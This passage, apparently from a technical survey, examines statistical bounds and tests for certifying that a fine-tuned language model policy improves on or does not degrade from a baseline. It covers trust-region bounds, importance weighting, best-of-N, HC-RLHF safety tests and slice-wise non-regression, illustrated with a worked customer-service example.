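Later results for the method were mixed. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models with several methods and compared the methods' best scores on competition mathematics. Masking by the largest divergence, the variant closer to the theorem, did worse than GRPO on two of the four models, including the largest, where it scored 20.3% against 38.2%. Masking by the average was more reliable and did better than GRPO on three.

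*FlashREINFORCE* gives clearer support for rejecting whole responses. It compares this method with masking single tokens on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same measure of drift and the same threshold for both. Training with whole-response rejection was stable through 2,160 updates. With token masking, accuracy on one competition set fell from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3% by update 1,237.

### Measuring probability instead of ratios

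In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to PPO's use of token probability ratios to decide when a policy has moved too far. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio of 0.81 stays within the usual limits.

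*Divergence PPO* uses total variation or KL divergence instead. It drops a token from the update if this divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. To save memory, the simplest version compares only the probability of the sampled token under the two models.

In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could solve, methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while Divergence PPO reached almost perfect scores. The researchers traced the collapse to the updates, at most 0.5% of the total, that greatly lowered the probability of tokens in unsuccessful responses. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

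However, the simplified distance can't support a certificate, because it never exceeds the true distance and may be much smaller. Probability can move between unsampled tokens while the sampled token's probability stays the same.

### Bounds that use average drift

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound without a maximum over contexts. Let D̄ be the total variation distance at each token, summed over the response and averaged over the old model's responses. If no reward is larger than ξ in absolute value,

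$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_b) \ge L - 4\xi\bar{D}.$$

This inequality avoids the factor of T² because its proof uses the fact that the distance between two models' continuations is at most 1. But the average of |u_t − 1| is twice the token's total variation distance, so L is at most 2ξD̄ and the right-hand side is at most −2ξD̄. The inequality is a reason to limit drift during training, but it cannot certify an improvement, whatever the data.

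*DORA* (2026), which describes a system for asynchronous training, gives an older average-based bound for discounted rewards. The bound assumes that advantages and token ratios are bounded and that the old model can produce every token the new one can. Its penalty is proportional to the average token distance and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900. Language-model training usually doesn't discount the final reward, so γ is 1 and the penalty becomes infinite, as Qi and colleagues point out for bounds of this form.

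The first bound in *FlashREINFORCE* takes the largest KL divergence at each position and averages these maxima over positions. Call the result κ̄. If A_max is the largest absolute advantage under the old model, then for a fixed length T

$$|\text{error}| \le A_{\max}\,T^2\,\bar{\kappa}.$$

This allows a few positions to change more than others, but it still requires a maximum over all texts at each position. With κ̄ = 10^−4 and A_max = 1, the bound at 4,096 tokens is almost the same as the classical one.

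A second bound replaces the maxima with averages. Let k_i be the average KL divergence at position i over the old model's responses. Then

$$|\text{error}| \le 2A_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<t}k_i}.$$

The only remaining maximum is A_max, which is at most 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. We could estimate the k_i from samples, although a certificate would still need an upper confidence bound on them. However, the result is much weaker. If we spread the 0.01 nats from Li and colleagues' example evenly over 4,096 tokens, the bound is about 386.

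The training method uses a measure that takes less compute and, like the simplified distance in Divergence PPO, considers only the sampled token. The method rejects a response if the measure's average is too high. According to the paper, passing this check does not put an upper limit on the true divergence.

### Stricter limits on early tokens

A change to one token can affect every token after it, so CPPO, a method by Mao and colleagues, limits changes more strictly at the start of a response than at the end. It also limits the running average of the changes so far, with more weight on early tokens.

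Suppose ε is the largest distance allowed at any token and a is the limit on the weighted running average. Their theorem says that

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_b) \ge L - 2\xi T(T-1)\,\varepsilon a.$$

Both limits must hold throughout every response the old model could write, and the weights must not fall faster towards the end of a response than the number of remaining tokens. The bound replaces one factor of ε in the classical bound with a. This helps if the average change is much smaller than the largest one, but the factor of T² remains.

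For one of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the researchers used a = 0.015 and allowed a distance of 0.15 at the first token, rising to about 0.19 at the last. The theoretical penalty is about an eighth of what it would be with a uniform limit of 0.15, but it is still more than 350,000 with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1.

The training procedure doesn't enforce the theorem's assumptions either. CPPO drops a token's contribution to the update if it exceeds a limit and would move the ratio further from 1, but this doesn't undo changes already made. Updates from other tokens can also change the same probabilities.

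As a training method, CPPO outperformed Divergence PPO on all four models, by 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points. Performance fell when the researchers shuffled the same token limits across positions. This supports the idea that changes to early tokens require more caution, even though the numerical guarantee is useless at these lengths.

### A limit that needs no reward data

The surrogate is unnecessary if the aim is only to limit how far expected reward can fall. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most D, the total variation distance between their distributions over whole responses, averaged over prompts. In Li and colleagues' example, D is 0.05, so switching to the candidate can lower expected reward by at most 0.05, even though the best bound on the surrogate's error is 4.1.

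The same fact limits when the surrogate bounds can certify a gain. The best bound is 4TεD, and the true gain can't exceed D, so a surrogate that doesn't overstate the gain can pass the test only if 4Tε is below 1. At 4,096 tokens, no next-token distribution may then change by more than 0.006 percentage points in any context.

We can estimate D from the old model's replies without scoring them:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_b[\max(0,\,1-w)].$$

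However large the importance weight w is, max(0, 1 − w) lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality works at any response length. With 10,000 replies to independent messages and δ = 0.05, its margin is 0.012. If the estimated distance is 0.05, the retailer can certify that the tuned model's success rate is at most 6.2 points below the old model's.

This certifies non-degradation within a tolerance of 0.062 for every reward between 0 and 1 at once, including ones that nobody has measured. For example, the share of replies that reveal a customer's address can't rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. That may be far too weak for a rare harm, since a leak rate of 0.1% could still rise to 6.3%.

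The calculation requires accurate probabilities for whole responses. If the recomputation errors resembled those of the clone in *Causal Judge Evaluation* and were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats, the calculated distance between a model and itself would be about 0.26 instead of 0.

Pinsker's inequality also applies to whole responses. It gives D ≤ √(K/2), where D is the total variation distance and K is the total KL divergence per response. To keep this bound within a tolerance of 0.02, K must be at most 0.0008 nats. The smallest change that *Retaining by Doing* reports is about 0.4 nats, which gives a bound of 0.45. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the largest value D can take, so it no longer restricts D.

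Calculating D exactly doesn't help much after a change of several nats. In the 55/45 example with 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 5 nats and D is about 0.89. Suppose a reply satisfies customers only if it uses the favoured word at most 525 times. The old model would satisfy them about 95% of the time and the tuned model only 6%. A different reward could make the tuned model better without changing D.

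Ordinary training can produce changes of this size within a few updates. In one *FlashREINFORCE* run, where responses were about four updates old, the simplified KL measure was between 0.0007 and 0.0009 nats per token. At that rate, a 4,000-token response accumulates about 3 nats, and the true divergence may be higher.

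## Model changes small enough to certify from logged data

An importance-weighted test can still accept a candidate that stays close to the logging policy, and some changes that small are worth making.

### A budget of ln n nats

The threshold of e^L responses from Chatterjee and Diaconis also limits how far the candidate can be from the logging policy. With n logged responses, the KL divergence from the candidate to the logging policy can be at most about ln n nats, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 responses.

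In practice, the change must be much smaller than 11.5 nats, where the estimate only begins to work. For small changes spread over a long reply, the second moment of the weight is about e^(2L). A standard error of 0.01 from 100,000 responses requires a second moment of about 10 or less, so L can be at most about 1.15 nats.

Rare events reduce the budget further. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) examines the version of the theorem for estimates that must be accurate relative to a small probability. This version uses the KL divergence from the candidate's responses *in which the event occurs* to the logging policy. If the tuned model leaks an address in 2% of replies, and leaks are unrelated to the importance weights, this adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the divergence, leaving 7.6 of the 11.5 nats.

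A large gain needs very little of this budget. Suppose 70% of the old model's replies to each message would settle the complaint. A policy that wrote only those replies, in their original proportions, would always succeed. Its weights would be 1/0.7 for a success and 0 for a failure, and its KL divergence from the old model would be ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, at any reply length. Ordinary fine-tuning typically uses far more because it also changes wording, length and other things that don't affect whether the complaint is settled. These changes make the weights more variable.

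### Selecting the best of N replies

Best-of-N sampling, which sends the customer the highest-scoring of N replies from the old model, changes less of what doesn't matter.

For a reply y, let F be the probability that the old model writes a reply scoring no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it writes one scoring strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the system sends y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N, assuming no two replies tie. All N replies must score no higher than y, but they can't all score lower. The old model writes y with probability F − F⁻, so the importance weight is

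$$w=\frac{F^N-(F^-)^N}{F-F^-}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}F^{\,N-1-k}(F^-)^k\;\le\;N.$$

The sum has N terms and none exceeds 1. Reply length doesn't appear in it.

When scores are continuous, F and F⁻ are equal and the weight is N·F^(N−1). Under the old model, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]=\int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many earlier papers treated as the exact value. For example, if the old model has two equally likely replies, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

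| N | Largest weight | Second moment | KL, at most | Logged replies for a standard error of about 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.64 nats | 23,000 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.3 | 1.84 nats | 83,000 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 3.17 nats | 320,000 |

The 55/45 model needed 210 million replies of 1,000 tokens for the same precision.

#### Testing best-of-16

Suppose best-of-16 raises the retailer's success rate from 0.70 to 0.73. The retailer can estimate the gain by averaging (w − 1)R over its logs. A normal test at δ = 0.05 then needs about 36,000 logged replies for an 80% chance of passing. Subtracting 0.7 from every reward first doesn't change the mean, because w − 1 averages zero, and it reduces the number needed to about 10,000. The retailer must choose that constant without looking at the test data.

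The strict empirical Bernstein bound also works, and it needs no cap on the weights because none exceeds 16. With 100,000 replies its margin is about 0.022, so the lower bound would typically be near 0.708, which is enough to certify best-of-16 against a known baseline of 0.70.

The retailer can't get F from token probabilities. It has to sample more replies from the old model for each logged message, score them all, and see where the logged reply ranks. No customer needs to see the extra replies.

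If the retailer estimates F as the share of 100 extra replies that score lower than the logged one, the weights 16F^15 are biased upward, averaging 1.07 instead of 1. This bias could add about five points to a 70% success rate, more than the gain the retailer hopes to prove.

*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, has a formula that avoids this bias. It estimates the quality of best-of-N from a larger pool of M answers by counting how many groups of N each answer would win. Applied to a logged reply that ranks i-th from the bottom in a pool of M, the same count gives the weight

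$$\hat w = M\binom{i-1}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

This weight averages exactly 1 and never exceeds N. With 100 extra replies and N = 16, its second moment is 8.9, close to the ideal 8.3. With 15 extra replies, the weight is 16 if the logged reply beats them all and 0 otherwise, so the second moment rises to 16.

In *WebGPT*, one reward model selected the answers and another scored them. The resulting estimates predicted human preference well up to best-of-64, though the paper predicts they would be too high for sufficiently large N. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) uses the same formula with 64 responses per question and GPT-4o as the judge. Both papers scored every answer in the pool, but the retailer has a customer's reaction to only one.

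The limit on the weight also limits how much more common rare harms can become. Best-of-16 can't make any kind of reply more than 16 times as common, so a leak rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1.6%, however the scoring model ranks the replies.

A certificate for best-of-16 covers the procedure of generating 16 replies to every message and selecting one. If the retailer trains a model to imitate the selected replies, that model is a different policy with its own token ratios, and its importance weights may again be unusable.

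### Capping the candidate's probabilities

The same protection is available for any candidate if the retailer caps the policy itself. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, define a policy whose probabilities are proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi_c(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_b(y\mid x)\big).$$

One way to sample from this policy is to have the candidate write a reply, keep it with probability min(1, β/w), and try again if it is rejected. Increasing β moves the policy from close to the baseline to close to the candidate.

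The method uses the baseline's data to choose β. It raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss, with an allowance for the worst possible next loss, exceeds the user's limit.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a certified improvement test. It limits the expected loss, averaged over the datasets the method might receive, and adds a term for how much the choice of β depends on any single observation. It also assumes that the baseline already meets the limit. A user could therefore control the rate of false statements this way, but would need another test to show that the new policy is better.

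Prinster and colleagues tried the method on a simulated molecule-design problem with a 14-million-parameter language model. Each sequence had 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. Without control, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. Moderate limits, above 0.6, reduced wasted attempts and slightly improved the results.

With the cap, the system discards a larger share of replies as they get longer. In the 55/45 example with β = 8 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps about 28% of the tuned model's replies, and the capped policy's second moment is about 17, compared with 21,000 for the tuned model. At 4,000 tokens, it keeps only about one reply in 240. Rescaling the remaining probabilities then allows weights of up to about 1,900, despite the cap of 8.

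### Switching between whole models

Another way to stay near the baseline is to send each message to the tuned model with probability α and to the old model otherwise. The weight of a reply under this mixture is

$$w_\alpha = 1-\alpha+\alpha w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_\alpha-1=\alpha(w-1).$$

The mixture's gain over the old model and the noise in the estimate of that gain are both α times those of the tuned model. A t-test of strict improvement divides the estimated gain by its noise, so α cancels and the mixture passes exactly when the tuned model would.

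In the 55/45 example with 1,000 tokens, setting α = 0.001 lowers the second moment of the weights from 21,000 to 1.02, which raises the effective sample size to about 98% of the actual sample size. This improvement can be misleading, because the retailer still needs as many logs as before to prove that the new model is better.

Mixing does help when the test has a tolerance. Suppose the test allows the mixture to lose up to two points (0.02) relative to the old model. With α = 0.1, the retailer only has to show that the tuned model is no more than 20 points worse than the old one. With α = 0.02, every model passes without any data, because the mixture can't lose more than two points. Such a certificate can justify a small trial, but it isn't evidence that the tuned model is good.

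### Mixing at each token

The two models can also share every reply. At each position, the system draws the next token from (1 − α) times the old model's distribution plus α times the tuned model's. The token ratio is now 1 + α(u_t − 1), so its variance falls from c to α²c. The second moment of the full weight becomes

$$(1+\alpha^2c)^T\approx e^{\alpha^2cT}.$$

To keep this constant as replies get longer, α must shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

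Suppose a 4,000-token reply settles a complaint with probability 0.4 + 0.6s, where s is the share of its words that are the tuned model's favoured word. The old model succeeds 70% of the time and the 55/45 model 73%, so the gain from mixing is 3α percentage points. The last column gives the number of logged replies needed for an 80% chance of certifying this gain at δ = 0.05, using a normal test with 0.7 subtracted from each reward.

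| α | Share of favoured word | Second moment | Gain | Logged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 2 × 10^17 | 3.0 points | 3 × 10^20 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 22,000 | 1.5 points | 125 million |
| 0.2 | 51% | 5.0 | 0.6 points | 140,000 |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 1.5 | 0.3 points | 71,000 |

Switching between whole models with α = 0.1 gives the same 0.3-point gain but still needs 3 × 10^20 logged replies. Mixing at each token makes the gain provable because the noise falls much faster than the signal.

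This result depends on a reward that responds to many small changes independently. If a reply succeeded only when it contained the favoured word at least 2,200 times, the mixture with α = 0.1 would almost never do so, and its gain would be practically zero. The deployed system must also run both models at every token.

The 2015 improvement test already used this kind of mixing. Thomas and colleagues mixed each candidate's action probabilities with the initial policy's to limit how far the result could move from the initial policy. With equal weights (α = 0.5), for example, an action that the initial policy chose 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% in the mixture.

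The same method allows much larger changes on short problems. If each action's ratio has a variance of 0.25, then α = 0.45 gives a second moment of about 2.7 over 20 decisions. Over 4,000 decisions, α must be 0.03 to give the same second moment.

### Choosing a prompt, a tool or a model

The retailer can avoid long products of token ratios by changing only a choice made before the text generator runs. Suppose the system picks one of two written instructions for each reply, and the logging policy picks them equally often. If a candidate policy always picks the second instruction, logged replies that used it get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. The second moment of the weight is 2 for replies of any length, because the generator's token probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

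The logging policy still has to try the alternatives often enough. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft learned this with a bot that chose whether to offer a solution, ask a clarifying question or give up. At first, a production system took its preferred action most of the time and otherwise chose at random.

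Karampatziakis and colleagues give an example with 20 actions and a 10% exploration rate. A candidate that agrees with the logging policy half the time has an effective sample size of 1% of the logs. The logging policy takes each action it does not prefer 0.5% of the time, so the candidate's choices have weights of 200 when the two disagree. The team got more useful estimates by exploring mainly among plausible actions. Penalising new policies for moving away from the logging policy also raised the effective sample size by up to fivefold, with little effect on the average reward.

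The coaching policies in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* chose among eight combinations of tool (none, web search, code or email) and style (concise or detailed). Very few of their ratios reached the cap.

The results were inconclusive even though the weights were moderate. The pilot had seven users and 280 rated turns. A policy of always using a tool had an estimated total reward of 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The estimate for never using one was 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The always-tool policy also had the lowest score of the four policies on an unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, so the ranking depended on how the researchers combined the rewards. The policy appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but with seven users in the pilot, this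 group must have been very small. The system had not stored the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers had to estimate them.

The estimates cover only single turns, but the logged conversations reflect the old policy's earlier choices. A coach that always used tools would soon be having conversations unlike the logged ones. Correcting for that requires multiplying the ratios across turns. If each ratio has a variance of 0.25, the second moment of the product grows from 1.25 after one turn to 28 after 15, and the pilot recorded only 23 sessions.

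### Many small steps

Small changes can add up if the retailer collects new logs after each accepted change. In the example with 4,000-token replies, it could raise the share of the favoured word from 50% to 55% in five steps of one percentage point, each with a second moment of about 5.

As with repeated runs of the original test, the total error rate over k rounds can be as high as kδ. Because the rounds share training data, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) leaves open whether the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds.

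To keep the total at δ, the retailer can divide it equally over a planned number of rounds. If it doesn't know when it will stop, it can use δ/[k(k + 1)] in round k. These levels add up to no more than δ because

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)=\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\right).$$

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works even when each candidate depends on all the earlier results. The retailer must fix the candidate and its share of δ before seeing that round's test data. The chance of a false acceptance in round k is then at most that round's share, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the shares, including those used on failed attempts.

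With δ = 0.05, the first round's share is 0.025 and the tenth's is 0.00045. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient when both models answer the same fresh prompts. For an 80% chance of accepting a three-point gain, that size is about 23,000 prompts in the first round, 36,000 in the tenth and 50,000 in the hundredth.

The requirement grows slowly, but a test set of fixed size can lose much of its power. In one simulation with a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, the chance of acceptance was 28.7% at a significance level of 0.05 and 4.6% at the stricter level used in the tenth round. No test limited to 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6% at that stricter level.

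Importance weighting also affects which policies are accepted over a sequence of tests. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that candidates similar to the deployed policy have less noisy estimates and therefore pass more easily. A better but less similar policy may fail just because the logs contain little evidence about it. They propose deploying several different accepted policies at once, so the next logs cover more alternatives. Their guarantee applies to each round separately, so a user would still have to divide δ across rounds for a guarantee over the whole sequence.

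At δ = 0.01 per round, the retailer's five steps would each need about 230,000 logged replies, or about 1.2 million in all. That is far fewer than 3 × 10^20, but every round needs new labels. If human raters or an automatic check supply them, the retailer can label the tuned model's own replies. It could then test the full change from 0.70 to 0.73 with about 2,800 labelled replies from each model at δ = 0.05, without importance weights or intermediate steps. Reweighting is still useful when only customers can supply the reward and the retailer won't show them replies from a model that hasn't passed the test.

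## Tests that score newly generated responses

A fresh-response test takes prompts not used in training, has the candidate policy write a reply to each, and scores the replies. Because the candidate wrote every reply, each has an importance weight of 1, and the plain average of the scores estimates the candidate's expected reward.

### Why length and vocabulary drop out

A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however long the reply is. The standard error of an average over n prompts is therefore at most 1/(2√n), which doesn't depend on the horizon T or the vocabulary size V. In the 55/45 example, reweighting needed 210 million logged replies of 1,000 tokens to reach a standard error of 0.01, while 2,500 fresh replies of any length are enough. The work of generating and scoring each reply still grows roughly in proportion to its length.

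What matters is the number of independent prompts. If the retailer takes m messages and has the model write k replies to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x(V(x))}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}{mk},$$

where V(x) is the model's expected score on message x and σ²(x) is the variance between its replies to that message. Extra replies shrink only the second term. Someone who treats 100 replies to each of ten messages as 1,000 independent scores will usually compute a margin that is far too small.

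### How many prompts a test needs

All the figures below use δ = 0.05.

| Test | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound on one model's scores, margin 0.01 | 15,000 |
| Hoeffding bound on the difference between two models, margin 0.01 | 60,000 |
| Paired t-test, standard deviation 0.3, margin 0.01 | 2,400 |
| The same t-test, 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 | 5,600 |
| Win rate of 51%, 80% chance of detecting it | 15,500 |

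The second Hoeffding figure is four times the first because a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1. The two t-test figures differ because a margin of 0.01 isn't enough to detect a gain of 0.01 reliably. With 2,400 prompts, the lower bound would be above zero only about half the time. In the last row, a judge sees both models' replies to each prompt and picks one. Small preferences take many comparisons to prove, but a win rate of 55% would take only about 620.

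A *paired* test gives both models the same prompts and averages the differences in their scores. If scores are 0 or 1, a prompt adds noise only when one model succeeds and the other fails, so a standard deviation of 0.3 in the differences means this happens on about 9% of prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers a model with 50% accuracy and a compressed version whose results differ on 10% of prompts. In this example, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference to a fifth of what two independent samples would give.

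The retailer needed about 2,800 replies from each model to detect an improvement from 0.70 to 0.73 with separate samples. If both models answer the same messages, a paired test needs about 890 messages, assuming the tuned model succeeds where the old one fails on 8% of them and the reverse happens on 5%.

An exact version of the test avoids the normal approximation. It counts the prompts that only the candidate gets right (wins) and those that only the baseline gets right (losses). If the candidate is no better than the baseline, each of these prompts is a win with probability at most 1/2, so the binomial distribution gives an upper bound on the chance of seeing at least that many wins. Wu and colleagues used this test on an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws from a pool of held-out images for each candidate. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the test accepted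 it. The next was 0.43 percentage points better on the development data but had 401 wins and 405 losses on the test draws, so the earlier model was kept.

### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a June 2025 paper by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, presents a five-step fine-tuning method called HC-RLHF. The method includes a test that scores newly generated responses.

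1. Train one network to predict helpfulness (the reward) and another to predict harm (the cost), each from its own set of human comparisons.
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
3. Train a candidate to maximise reward, with a KL penalty, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ.
4. Have the candidate answer the safety prompts, and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost with a t-test.
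5. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

The pessimistic constraint in step 3 is

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_s}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where B is the batch size, n_s is the number of safety prompts, and t_B and t_s are quantiles of Student's t distribution. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and a batch of 128, for example, K is about 0.5. The final test adds only about 0.02 standard deviations. Candidates that satisfy the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily, even if their training estimates were somewhat lucky.

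#### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, at δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. For each trial, they resampled 1,000 training examples from the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set.

Thirty trials without a failure only bound the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 9.5% would still produce 30 clean trials 5% of the time. That bound is barely under the permitted 10%, and it assumes independent trials, but these weren't fully independent because they resampled shared data. A test that accepted every candidate would also have had a perfect record, because no candidate failed. The result supports the pessimistic training, but it doesn't show that the safety test can catch an unsafe model.

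A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost during training but has no confidence margin or final test. The experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Lower thresholds are stricter.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
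| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The pattern is what we would expect if the extra margin helps, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the single trial can't establish a failure rate.

#### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the average cost in the safety sample follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation with 4,000 scores of moderate size, but rare extreme costs can make it inaccurate. If a reply usually costs −1 but one in 10,000 costs 20,000, the average cost is about 1, above a threshold of 0. But 67% of samples of 4,000 replies contain only costs of −1, and every such sample passes. Learned costs are unlikely to be so extreme. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs to have a known range but doesn't assume normality. If costs lie between −20 and 20, its margin with 4,000 replies is about 0.68.

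The responses must also come from the candidate, because the proof relies on the average cost of the prompt-response pairs in the safety set being an unbiased estimate of the candidate's cost. If the responses came from an older model, the test would certify the older model's cost. The algorithm as printed also leaves τ out of the safety test, so anyone using a threshold other than 0 has to subtract it from each cost first.

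Finally, future prompts must resemble the test prompts, an assumption that Chittepu and colleagues state explicitly. Deployment can change the prompts. If customers learn that the tuned model gives refunds readily, more of them will ask for one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tries to correct for such shifts when an agent repeatedly modifies itself, but does not prove that the whole self-modification loop is safe.

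Even if all these conditions hold, the certificate only shows that a learned cost is below a threshold. If the baseline's average cost is −5 and the candidate's is −3, the candidate can pass at τ = 0 despite being more harmful by the test's own measure. A cost of 0 also has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost network only on comparisons and omit the Safe RLHF terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. A test of whether the candidate is no worse than the baseline would subtract the baseline's cost from the candidate's on each prompt, which would also cancel the arbitrary zero point.

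The paper does compare its tuned models with the original models, but not as part of the certificate. For Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4o-mini judged the tuned model's response less harmful on 85 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 7. The next section discusses whether such judges and learned scores reflect what people want.

### Losses that an average hides

A model can improve on average while getting worse for customers who write in Polish. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) therefore test each group of prompts, or *slice*, against its own tolerance, and a release has to pass in every slice.

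By contrast, a common rule releases a model unless some slice shows statistically significant harm. Noise makes this rule easier to pass. In the paper's simulation, each slice had 512 examples. One slice lost 0.022, more than the tolerated 0.02, while the others improved. The table gives the probability of releasing this harmful model.

| Rule | 1 slice | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.9% |
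| No significant harm found | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Loss shown to be within tolerance in every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The second rule gets worse with more slices because correcting for the number of tests makes harm harder to establish. Kübler and colleagues' test is of this kind, since it flags a model only when losses significantly outnumber wins. It is useful for detecting damage, but it doesn't certify the models it doesn't flag.

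The last rule needs no such correction, because a harmful model has to pass in the slice it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But good models fail more often. Suppose the model is unchanged in every slice and the tolerance is 0.05. According to the paper's formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, 7,200 examples are enough for an 80% chance of passing with one slice. With 32 slices, 12,700 examples per slice are enough for the same chance, or about 406,000 in all. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on a public set of digit images, it returned the old model in every run because it had too little data.

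The same arithmetic applies to capabilities such as coding, translation and medical advice. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs about 2.5 times as many prompts.

Slices also have to be chosen in advance, and large changes can cancel out within a slice. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned models on medicine or law. Outside the intended subject, net accuracy moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of answers switched between right and wrong. They propose a different certificate, which limits how often the model's decisions change outside a region that the developer declares before training. It needs no labels, and some specially trained updates passed at a 5% limit with a few hundred to a few thousand samples.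 It worked only for outputs such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even with the model unchanged, and no update passed.

### Testing many candidates on the same prompts

A test can generate new replies and still reuse the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 slightly harmful candidates on one test set, and at least one candidate passed in 97.5% of searches. Dividing δ by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

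That correction is enough when the candidates are fixed in advance, but not when each candidate depends on earlier results, because the search can then fit quirks of the particular prompts. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied this in small Qwen models while another language model repeatedly rewrote their instructions. The usual rule keeps any edit that raises the score on a small fixed set, here 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, this rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no benefit on other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

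#### Tests that can stop early

PACE replaces that rule with a *sequential* test, which checks the evidence after every prompt and stops when it is strong enough. An ordinary t-test isn't reliable when used this way, because if someone keeps checking it and stops at the first pass, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline will almost certainly pass eventually.

The sequential test works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 1 + λ each time the candidate beats the baseline on a prompt and by 1 − λ each time it loses. Ties leave the stake unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the stake doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the test accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20.

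PACE sets λ to 0.5, so eight wins in a row are enough for it to accept a candidate. In another experiment, where one edit was clearly beneficial, it accepted only that edit. Such large bets suit large improvements, because the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the prompts on which the models differ. The retailer's tuned model, with 8% wins and 5% losses, wins 62% of them, so roughly a third of the time the test would never accept it, even with unlimited messages. With λ = 0.2, the test would accept it after about 900 messages on average, close to the 890 that the fixed-size test needs. Wu and colleagues split the stake among several values of λ so that they don't have to guess the right one.

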